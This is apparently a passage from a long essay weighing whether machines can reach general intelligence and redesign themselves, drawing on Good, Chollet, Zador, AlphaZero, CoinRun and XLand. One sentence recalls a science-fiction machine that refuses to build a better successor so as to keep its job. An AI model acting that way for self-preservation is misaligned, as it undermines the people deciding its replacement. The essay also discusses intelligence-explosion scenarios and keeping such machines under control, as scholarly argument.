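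DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with the rules of Go and a learning algorithm, and trained by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Its network had millions of parameters, but in principle anyone could reproduce them exactly by running the same short program with the same random numbers. Their algorithmic complexity is therefore low. The training turned the rules into good moves, which is an example of the working out of consequences that Turing defended.

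The bound does matter for facts that do not follow from the program. A machine that takes no input could become excellent at Go and still never find out whether a drug works. Once a machine takes input, that input also counts on the right-hand side of the inequality, and a camera can supply more bits in a minute than most programs contain.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a similar argument by Hector Zenil that systems like language models cannot improve without limit by training on their own output. They would need a continuing signal from outside or a way to build symbolic models. Another result in the survey is that no finite amount of self-modification takes a system beyond its class of computation. Going beyond it would require something like an oracle, a device that answers questions no program can. A system could still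 become a much better designer without leaving its class, since weak and superb Go programs belong to the same one. Chen and colleagues say that none of these results limits what machines can achieve through bounded self-improvement under human direction.

### Dembski's conservation of information

William Dembski, a mathematician and a leading advocate of intelligent design, asks where a program's success comes from. In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), he and the engineer Robert Marks proposed a way to measure how much knowledge of the problem helps a search.

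Suppose one of 1,024 boxes contains a prize and you may open one box. A blind guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. A hint that narrows the choice to four boxes raises the chance to 1 in 4, which is 256 times as high. Dembski and Marks would say that the hint supplies 8 bits of "active information", because 256 is 2 to the power of 8.

Now suppose you pick a search method at random from a collection that does not favour any box. On average, such methods do no better than a blind guess. So at most one in 256 of them can succeed at least a quarter of the time, because otherwise the average would be higher. In general, if a method multiplies the chance of success by some factor, the chance of picking a method at least that good is at most one divided by that factor. Dembski concludes that searches pass on information without creating it, and that the information ultimately comes from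 an intelligence.

When a machine appears to design something, it is fair to ask how much of the design people supplied. Richard Dawkins once wrote a program that evolved random letters into a line from *Hamlet*, but it scored each attempt by comparing it with that line, so the program contained the answer from the start. Brooks similarly complained that researchers move human work elsewhere and then fail to count it.

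But the theorem compares a good method with one drawn at random and without bias, much as the no-free-lunch theorem weights all rules equally. A program that designs learning systems can do better than draw at random, because each test gives it information about its environment. The mathematics does not require that information to come from a mind. In Go it comes from the rules, whose inventors did not know the strategies that AlphaGo Zero would find. Dembski can still reasonably ask why the world has regularities that a search can use, but a machine can use them whatever the answer is.

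### Proof and testing

A machine that redesigns itself needs some way to tell whether a change is an improvement. In 2003, the German AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It changes its own code only after proving that the change will help.

The machine starts with a program that acts in the world, another that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its environment and the reward it should maximise. The proof-searching program looks for a proof that switching to particular new code now will bring more expected reward than keeping the old code and searching further. Since the alternative includes all the improvements that further search might find, such a proof also shows that it isn't worth waiting for a better change. The new code can replace any part of the machine, including the program that searches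 for proofs.

One could write such axioms for noughts and crosses in an afternoon, but nobody has a complete formal description of a city street or of the people who might use a chatbot. Even with good axioms, no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. Blind search for proofs is also impractically slow, since an alphabet of ten symbols allows 10 to the power of 50 candidate proofs of 50 symbols. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some changes may be improvements even though no proof of this exists.

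Another problem arises if the new code will act on its own proofs, because the old code would need to prove that whatever the new code proves is true. A consistent formal system powerful enough for this work cannot prove this about its own proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that a machine requiring such a proof could therefore approve only successors with weaker axioms. Its descendants would degenerate, like machines below von Neumann's threshold.

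Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reports that such proofs remain extremely difficult to construct. Later systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test changes instead. If the old code solves 200 of 500 problems and the new code solves 230, the system keeps the new code. Testing requires no theory of the environment, but the gain may be due to luck or may not carry over to other problems.

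Many researchers now test self-improving systems. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) covers 114 studies that built a self-improvement loop, ran it and reported the outcome. Of the 45 self-improving systems examined in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), 69 per cent check their changes against something a machine can score, such as a test suite or an answer key. The procedure that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program, so it does not improve along with the system. Where no reliable test exists, the loop can stall. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak that verification is the real gap on the way to autonomous systems.

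### Good's intelligence explosion

The successor claim needs only one machine that designs a better one. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that the process would continue and speed up. His argument is very short, and it helps to write out the steps he left unstated:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.
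2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will design better machines than people can.
3. Each better machine will also be a better designer, by enough to improve on itself in turn.
4. Nothing will stop the machines from using this ability.

Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

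Good supported the first premise by guessing that if people could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, doubling the cost would probably make it ultraintelligent. In 1962 he had started lower, with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard and that more money would turn into a baby and then a baby Newton. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought this unlikely. On the fourth premise, he recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could gradually improve itself instead.

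The second premise has a gap. Good compared the machine with any single person, but thousands of people design computers, building on decades of earlier work. A machine could be cleverer than each of them and still design worse computers than they do together. Copying the machine many times might close this gap, and Good had already suggested linking machines so that they act as one.

The third premise is the weakest. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. It could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not always better designers, or if further increases in intelligence bring smaller and smaller gains in design ability.

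If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains are 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and keep halving, the total gain never exceeds 22 per cent. Every machine in this second series designs a better one, so the successor claim is true throughout, yet there is no explosion. Turing had drawn a similar distinction with an atomic pile, where the disturbance from one neutron dies away if the pile is small but grows if it is large enough. He wondered whether a machine could respond to ideas as the larger pile responds to neutrons, but he did not claim to have shown that it could.

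The argument that machines can design better machines can hold even if, as LeCun objects, nothing is generally intelligent. Chalmers shows that it requires only one ability that helps to create systems with more of that ability. Programming might be such an ability, if better programmers can write programs that are even better at programming. Other abilities would then improve only if they depend on programming.

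### Chollet and diminishing returns

François Chollet argued against the third premise in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. According to the summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet calls intelligence situational. He argues that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation. In his view, our environment limits us more than our brains do at present, so a better brain by itself would not achieve much.

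The essay also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, but this argument is weak. A commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* gave the usual reply, that a superintelligent machine would only have to outperform people in this universe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disputed the claim that exceptionally intelligent people do not achieve exceptional things, citing Newton and Einstein as counterexamples.

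Chollet's point about civilisation is better, but it affects machines less than he suggests. A machine can use the same libraries, laboratories and computers as people do. Unlike a person, it can also copy itself, change the copy and compare the two. It would still have to wait for experiments and new chips, which could slow it down a good deal.

Chollet's strongest argument is that research gets harder. Mind Matters (2018) reports his view that intelligence will keep increasing with the help of AI, but at a linear pace, as in other sciences. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives two examples of research getting harder. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor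 research fell eighteen-fold, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research. Thorstad also warns against assuming that a rising curve will continue, citing a 1960 model in which world population reached infinity by 2026.

In these fields, however, better products did not supply many more researchers. Suppose each generation of machines takes twice as much research to design as the one before. If each generation also does research three times as fast as the last, each design takes two-thirds as long as the previous one, and progress accelerates even though research is getting harder. If each generation is only one and a half times as fast, each design takes a third longer. So diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion, but machines' research speed would have to grow faster than the amount of research each generation requires. Measured speed-ups in AI research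 bear on whether it can.

A shortage of computing power may also hold back automated researchers. Whitfill and Wu, whose work Chen and colleagues describe, used data from four AI companies to estimate whether extra research labour can make up for such a shortage. One of their models implies that it can, but the other, which accounts for the size of the largest training runs, implies that labour and computing power have to grow together. If the second model is right, a million automated researchers might be idle most of the time for lack of computing power.

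### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith deny it in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and body, that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can model a complex system well enough to reproduce what it does. They conclude that no computer will have human-like general intelligence.

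A complex system, in this argument, is something like the weather or a living cell. Its parts and their interactions keep changing, and its past is not a representative sample of its future. More training data would not solve this problem, because all data come from the past.

Chalmers had answered some earlier arguments of this type, by Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose. He argued that if the brain is a mechanism that works in a way ordinary programs cannot, people might build artificial systems that work the same way. This only partly answers Landgrebe and Smith, whose claim is about computers. A more direct reply is that a machine can match what a system does without modelling that system, as when Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of his brain.

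Landgrebe and Smith can answer that chess has fixed rules, whereas conversation and social life do not. This difference is a good reason to doubt that a system trained once will cope indefinitely. But people also have only the past to learn from, and they manage by continuing to learn. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will not master human language. Their book appeared shortly before language models that can converse on most subjects came into general use.

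Even if the argument succeeded, it would count mainly against Good's first premise. Much of machine design has fixed rules and measurable results. A program can check whether a new chip layout is faster, or whether a new training method reaches the same accuracy with less computation, without modeling anyone's mind.

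## What evolution and childhood show

Both sides of the dispute accept the human mind as one case of general intelligence, except for LeCun and others who reject the term. No engineer designed the human mind; it evolved through natural selection, which kept whichever variants left more offspring. Over several hundred million years, this process produced humans, who can learn algebra, from earlier animals with nervous systems.

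| Input | Natural selection | A child learning to talk | A language model in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Nobody sets one | Understand other people and get them to understand | Predict the next word |
| Environment | The Earth and everything living on it | A home, with people who talk | Text that people wrote |
| Starting structure | The previous generation | A brain that grew according to its genes | A network that engineers laid out, with random numbers in it |
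| Learning rule | Chance variation and inheritance | Changes in the connections between brain cells | A procedure that engineers chose |
| Test of success | Surviving offspring | Other people's responses | The word that actually comes next |

If a process without foresight produced a general brain, generality does not require a designer, which counts against the origin claim in principle. Dembski and other advocates of intelligent design would reject the premise, but few biologists would. A defender can still say that the origin claim is about machines and a brain is not a machine, but must then name a difference that matters, as Landgrebe and Smith tried to do. *The neuroscience of transformers* describes the brain as an existence proof that large networks of fairly simple units can support flexible thought, though it also lists substantial differences between brains and artificial networks.

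Lineages of animals gained new structure because selection acted on the structure itself, whereas the noughts-and-crosses program never gained an entry for a draughts board. The limits claim is therefore stronger for a system whose structure stays fixed while it learns. Evolution doesn't bear on the successor claim, since no animal designed its offspring. It also doesn't show whether people or machines could repeat the result with the resources available to them. That depends partly on how much of human intelligence is inherited and how much is learned.

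### A genome too small to list the brain's connections

*A critique of pure learning*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), compares the information in the human genome with the information needed to list the connections in the brain it helps to build. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so holds 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits in total, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses (connections) each, or 100 trillion synapses. Identifying the neuron at the far end of a synapse takes about 37 bits, because 2 to the power of 37 is a little over 100 billion. A full list of connections would therefore need 3.7 million billion bits, about 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if all of it were used to describe the brain.

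The genome of the worm *C. elegans* has room to list every connection in its nervous system, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. The wiring is nearly the same in every worm of an inbred strain. The human genome is too small for such a list and can only contain rules for growing a brain. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Another of Zador's examples is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This rule also fits on one line, but it leaves nearly all of the wiring to be learned.

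Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate rather than learned. Spiders can hunt from birth and colts walk within hours, which is too soon for any plausible learning method to explain. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents. The human genome holds under a gigabyte, which is far too little to list every synapse but enough to hold many rules for wiring the brain.

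In many cases inheritance supplies a framework and learning fills it in. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but each map depends on where the rat has been. Zador suggests that children may similarly inherit circuits that help them quickly learn whatever language is spoken around them. Humans rely on learning more than most animals do, and Zador calls us an outlier for the length of our childhood.

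Zador concludes that training an artificial network does what evolution and learning do separately in animals. Evolution is an outer loop that adjusts how animals learn over generations, and learning is an inner loop within one life. He also suggests that the genome's small size may be an advantage, because a genome with no room for details may favour general-purpose wiring. The parts of the brain that handle sight and hearing do have similar wiring.

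### Experiments with an artificial genome

Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested this idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used a large network to do a task and a much smaller "genomic" network to generate the large one. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small network outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to approximate the resulting connections, and then used it to generate a new large network. They ran this cycle 500 times in the first test, which used handwritten digits.

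The large network in that test had 636,010 parameters, 322 times as many as the small one's 1,973. A newly generated large network recognised 94 per cent of digits before any training of its own, compared with 10 per cent for a random network and about 98 per cent for a fully trained one. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy before training was 79 per cent. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, 92-fold compression gave 76 per cent before training, compared with 89 per cent after ordinary training.

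So a short description can encode a good deal of competence. The generated networks started at a higher level but did not learn any faster. They improved along the same curve as a random network that had reached that level. When the researchers moved a network from digits to pictures of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a random one, as if it first had to unlearn the digits.

Other tests gave better results. When the task changed from the colour photographs to house numbers, a network from the compressed description did as well as one that inherited every connection. When the researchers passed on only the first layer, which responds to simple visual features, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data instead of 4.8. Passing on only the last two layers slowed learning. Networks without compression often made a simulated cheetah tumble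 or slide on its back, whereas the compressed ones made it run normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also reports large compression without loss of performance on two tasks for recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves.

Compression therefore helped some skills carry over to closely related tasks, but nothing like general intelligence appeared. People chose each task, most of the architecture and the test of success. For efficiency, Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent in both loops rather than imitating natural selection. Gradient descent calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. They also let what a network learned feed back into its genome, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic.

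### A child's words and a model's words

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At that rate, a child hears 24 to 84 million words by the age of 12. Developers now typically train language models on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). A child would need roughly 140,000 to 500,000 years to hear one trillion. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank puts the gap at four or five orders of magnitude.

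Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition begun in 2023, try to train good language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) still describes children as extremely efficient learners from data and language models as inefficient ones. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and by that definition the models' inefficiency counts heavily against them.

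The comparison is not quite fair to language models, though. A model trained on a trillion words picks up law, chemistry and several programming languages, a range of knowledge no 12-year-old has. It also starts from random numbers, whereas a child starts with whatever evolution provided. But evolution cannot have provided any English, so at most it made children good at learning languages in general.

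Frank lists three possible explanations for the gap. Children may start with some concepts, they see and touch what people are talking about, and the people around them respond to what they do. The first explanation matters most for the debate over built-in structure.

### Core knowledge

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants have "core knowledge", a few innate systems for reasoning about objects, agents, number and space. In experiments she and her colleagues reported in 1992, four-month-olds watched a ball fall behind a screen. When the experimenters lifted the screen, the ball was sometimes below a solid shelf it could not have passed through. The infants looked longer at this than at a ball on top of the shelf, which suggests they expected solid things to stop each other, months before they could have learned this by stacking blocks.

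But by four months, a baby has spent about a thousand hours awake and looking. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) points out that researchers have attributed such surprise to learning from observation, in which the infant picks up regularities and predicts what will come next. Experiments that remove the relevant experience are more convincing. Zador cites monkeys that grew up without seeing any faces and still preferred faces when they first saw them.

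If Spelke is right, a general learner needs some built-in knowledge, and Sutton's advice to build in only methods of discovery goes too far. That would support Brooks's position more than it would support the claim that people must design general intelligence, since babies' core knowledge came from natural selection.

### Sixty-one hours from one child

Some researchers have tried to find out how much a network can learn from a child's experience without such knowledge. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1 per cent of the child's waking life in that period and provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances containing about 225,000 words.

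Their model had one network for images and another for utterances, and each turned its input into a list of numbers. Training made the two lists more alike when a frame and an utterance occurred together and less alike when they did not. The training data had no labels showing what a word meant or which object in a frame was being discussed.

In the test, the model got a word and four frames from the child's recordings, and had to pick the frame that matched the word. It was right 61.6 per cent of the time on 22 common concepts such as "ball", "car" and "stairs", where guessing would give 25 per cent. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the training data so that utterances no longer matched their frames, accuracy fell to 26.7 per cent. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, got 66.7 per cent on the same test.

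The model was much worse at generalising. On 64 kinds of object photographed against a white background, it was right 34.7 per cent of the time, whereas CLIP was nearly perfect. The model also made mistakes that a child probably would not, such as associating "hand" with sand because the adults mostly said the word when the child was playing with sand.

Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the work in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, using about 500 hours of video from three children and automatic transcripts. On 41 categories, the best models for the three children reached 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The lowest-scoring model was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things out of view. Training on about three and a half times as much data from the first child raised accuracy on the original test only to 63.2 per cent. Vong and Lake suggest that the extra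 footage showed more of the same scenes, or that some test items are hard for any model.

Brenden Lake, the senior researcher on the first study, told Scientific American that current models get more input than they need to generalise meaningfully. This seems right for common nouns. The experiments undermine the claim that a learner cannot start learning word meanings without innate constraints specific to language. They provide little evidence for or against Spelke's broader claim, because a model can pick out a picture of a ball without knowing that the ball still exists when it is hidden behind a screen.

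The model also had help that a child does not get. It received typed words with marked boundaries and went through the recordings many times. The child had already selected some of what was recorded by turning towards interesting things, and the adults had talked about what the child was looking at. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports Bowers's objection that such differences undermine any conclusion about children. The paper's own model went through the recordings once, in order, and still learned to match words with things, which answers one part of the objection.

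Building in some structure does help. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) gave a model a bias towards treating a scene as a set of objects. The model scored 2.6 percentage points higher than Vong and colleagues' model on a 15-concept version of the four-frame test. Spelke's view would predict this improvement, but it is small, and an object bias could be useful to a machine without being innate in children.

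### What evolution's success cost

Even if all of human intelligence came from selection and learning, repeating the process could take an impractical amount of computation. Zador attributes evolution's success to the experience of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. A rough estimate might assume a thousand quadrillion animals that each live for a year and have 100,000 neurons, with 1,000 synapses per neuron and one operation per synapse per second. The total is about 3 × 10^33 operations. A supercomputer that does a billion billion operations a second would need 100 million years to perform them. Other reasonable assumptions would change the answer by factors of millions in either direction.

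Engineers would not have to repeat all of evolution. Natural selection uses very little information from each life, roughly how many offspring survived, whereas gradient descent computes a correction for every parameter from every batch of examples. Much of that selection also acted on teeth, immune systems and other traits a machine does not need. Turing, too, expected a human experimenter to be faster than evolution. But nobody knows how much work these shortcuts would save.

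Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that intelligence may be very hard to produce even though blind evolution produced it on Earth. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion. Anyone who wonders how hard it is to produce would still live on a planet where it evolved, just as they would if the figure were one in ten. We therefore may not be able to infer from our own existence which figure is closer to the truth, and evolution on Earth may have needed extraordinary luck as well as a lot of computation.

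Shulman and Bostrom thought the argument could be partly or wholly rescued. Octopuses and crows evolved intelligence independently of our ancestors, and our existence did not depend on their doing so. This is some evidence that many of the steps towards intelligence are not flukes. The timing of events in the fossil record also limits how many very improbable steps there could have been. How much of the argument survives depends on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence. Some steps may also have been hard only for evolution. If the lucky accident was the first living cell, an engineer does not need to repeat it. In any case, the selection effect weakens only the inference about difficulty, because evolution would have produced general intelligence without a designer even if it was very lucky.

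Zador thinks that language and reason may be fairly easy to add once an animal has the abilities of a mouse, because vertebrates go back about 500 million years and modern humans only a few hundred thousand. He therefore proposed mouse-level intelligence as the next goal for AI. Language models have since become fluent without passing through that stage, which suggests that evolution's route is not the only one.

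Culture is another reason for caution. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that humans are distinguished by accurate social learning, which lets knowledge build up over generations. People had modern brains long before they had writing or algebra. So evolution produced creatures that could become very capable together, and a person who grew up alone would be a poor guide to what they can do.

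Language models get much of this accumulated culture directly, as text. In one sense, then, their breadth comes from people, as a defender of the origin claim could argue. But the people who wrote cookery books and court reports supplied the environment for learning without specifying what makes a learner general. Whether a system trained on their writing can go beyond what it contains is a separate question.

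### Bodies and autonomous learning

The comparison with animals also suggests that current systems may lack things such as embodiment. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop about neuroscience and AI, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) propose that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. By embodiment they mean that a system senses its surroundings, acts on them and receives the consequences. Such a system can try things and see what happens, and so build an understanding of its world that text alone might not give it.

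Fellous and colleagues' main evidence is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. This is weak evidence that intelligence requires one, because all those agents are also made of cells and related to one another. Bakshi, who likewise thinks that scaling alone will not produce general intelligence, acknowledges that the field has a sample of one and must separate what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have. Fellous and colleagues allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and they count simulated bodies as bodies. A program that learns by acting in a realistic virtual world could therefore meet their requirement without a physical body.

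Dupoux and his co-authors attribute the gap to how AI learns. A toddler with a new toy may shake it, watch another child use it, or listen to an adult's explanation, and switches between these without anyone arranging it. In AI, specialists collect the data, choose the order of training and design the rewards. Once the model is in use, they write, it learns "essentially *nothing*", and experts have to adapt it to new conditions. A model can use new information within a conversation, and a harness can save notes for later, but neither changes the model's parameters.

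This is good evidence for a modest version of the origin claim, that people still supply most of what makes today's systems learn. Dupoux and his co-authors think this could change. They propose a system that learns by observation and by action, with a controller that decides when to do which. They would build it using two loops, as in evolution. An inner loop would run through the system's "life", and an outer loop would adjust the controller and the starting state according to how well each life went. People would still have to choose the worlds for those lives and how to measure success, but they would no longer write the learning recipe by hand.

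## Experiments on whether training carries over to new tasks

Researchers can test the limits claim directly by training a system on some tasks and then giving it held-out tasks, which were not used in training. If the system fails at all of them, training has only tuned it for what it practised. Success is harder to interpret, because the makers may have built in a structure that happens to suit the new tasks. The most useful comparisons therefore keep the structure and the learning rule the same and change only how varied the training is.

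### AlphaZero and what its makers built in

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that could learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. The researchers gave it the rules of each game but no advice about how to play well.

AlphaZero's network assigns a probability to each move in a position and estimates how the game will end. A tree search then tries continuations, concentrating on moves with high probabilities, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides the next search.

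In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, in which it played games against itself on 5,000 specialised chips. When fully trained, it won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. In shogi it won 90 of 100 games against the champion program Elmo, and in Go it won 60 of 100 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

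Silver and colleagues used the same network design and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate copy for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Each trained network therefore fits the limits claim. The algorithm is less narrow, since nobody had to design a new one for shogi, but people still supplied the rules, the test of success, the network design, the search and the learning rule.

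In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) argued that DeepMind gave learning too much credit when it described its Go and chess programs as starting from a blank slate. He treated cognition as the product of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing the world, innate knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing except experience, but DeepMind's programmers had built in the tree search, the convolutional layers, the structure of the board and the rules. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated.

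Marcus compared these programs with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari games, which received only the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, and had no rules or tree search. He suspected that the Atari system would have failed at Go, and inferred that the later programs played better partly because of their extra structure.

Marcus had no experiment to confirm this, and some of the structure on his list proved unnecessary. AlphaZero did not use the rotation trick, even in Go, and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, which did, although the two programs also differed in other ways. Silver and colleagues considered convolutional networks less suited to chess, where a queen can cross the whole board, than to Go, yet the same design worked for both. Every version kept the tree search and the rules, so Marcus was right that AlphaZero did not start from nothing.

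Marcus's argument supports the origin claim less than it might seem to. The built-in parts made AlphaZero strong at board games but did not make it general. Marcus thought these parts were more specific to such games than anything people are born with, and he noted that the program could not play on a board of a different size without retraining.

### How many levels an agent needs

AlphaZero's training never varied the game, so its results cannot show how variety in training affects performance on new tasks. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A program generates as many levels as the researchers want.

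Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents with the same network and the same learning rule. The first eight practised on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth got a new level every time and saw about two million. All nine then played levels none of them had seen. The researchers repeated the experiment with a deeper network. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents completed.

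| Training levels | Simpler network, training levels | Simpler network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

An agent trained on 100 levels can do well on them by memorising when to jump in each one, but it then fails a third of new levels. An agent trained on two million levels cannot memorise them all, so it has to learn what an obstacle looks like and how to get past it. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so greater variety, not more practice, raised the success rate on new levels from 67 to 90 per cent.

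The network's design also mattered. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network completed 96 per cent of new levels and the simpler one completed 78 per cent. With only 100 training levels, the deeper network did no better than the simpler one.

Agents needed even more variety in a maze game, where they could see only the area around them and had to remember where they had been. After training on 1,000 mazes, they solved 92 per cent of those but 68 per cent of new ones. They needed about 64,000 training mazes to do as well on new mazes as on familiar ones. In a harder version of CoinRun, with several coins and moving monsters, agents that trained on unlimited levels did better even in training than agents that practised the same 100 levels. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels in a large set teach skills that help with the harder ones.

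This is a modest kind of generalisation, because a new level of CoinRun has the same goal, controls and dangers as the old ones. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, distinguishes between giving an agent more experience, more tasks under the same rules, and environments with different rules. It argues that agents given only the first two remain brittle when the rules, controls or feedback change. After CoinRun, DeepMind ran experiments that varied the goals and then the rules.

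### XLand

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world of ramps, platforms and coloured objects. An XLand task combines a layout, a goal for each player, and a set of other players. A program generates the goals by combining simple relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something, with "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for example, one player has to see the opponent, who has to stay out of sight. These few relations allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

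In DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), the agent sees the world from its own position and receives a description of its goal, but is not told when it is earning reward. Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million different tasks.

The researchers tested the final agent on 11,746 generated tasks held out from training and 42 tasks written by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag, which were also not in the training. The agent earned some reward in 95 per cent of the generated tasks. Stooke and colleagues traced the failures to tasks that no player could do, such as making an unwilling opponent pick something up. Earning some reward is easy, though, because being in the right place for a moment is enough. On the median task the agent scored 112 per cent of a reference level, but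 that level was set by DeepMind's own trained agents, so the score doesn't show how close the agent came to perfect play.

In one of the handmade tasks, the target stood on a platform with no ramp, which could not happen in training because the generator always made platforms accessible. The agent threw objects about until a slab landed against the platform, used a gadget to freeze the slab, and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues could not tell whether the agent was looking for a ramp or had just learned to move things around when it was stuck. DeepMind acknowledged that such behaviour often appears accidental, although it occurred consistently.

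The agent's failures show more clearly how training had shaped it. It walked into a chasm and stayed there, since nothing in training had ever trapped it. It could build one ramp but not the series of ramps that some tasks needed. When another player was following it and the goal was to get that player onto a particular floor, it did not lead the player there.

The agent learned the last of these tasks after half an hour of further training. On a selection of handmade tasks, the same amount of further training raised its average score from 39 to 77 per cent of the maximum, whereas an agent trained from scratch for the same time averaged 9 per cent and scored zero on most of them. The earlier training had therefore made new tasks easier to learn. Chollet would count the 3.4 million earlier tasks as experience, which is fair, but most of them had little to do with the new ones.

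XLand does not isolate the effect of variety, because agents given varied tasks without other help learned nothing useful. Most random tasks were too hard or too easy to learn from. Stooke and colleagues therefore wrote a filter that tried each candidate task several times and kept it only if the agent did better than a player acting at random but had not yet mastered the task. Without the filter, agents' scores on the tasks they found hard fell by about 65 per cent.

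They also designed part of the network around the logic of XLand's goals. The best possible score for the goal "A or B" is at least as high as for A alone, and they built this fact into the network. Replacing that part with a simpler design reduced performance by about 30 per cent. Marcus could reasonably add the original design to his list. People introduced a new environment, a new network and a new way of choosing tasks at the same time, so any of these might have helped the agent handle a broader range of tasks.

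### Learning new rules within minutes

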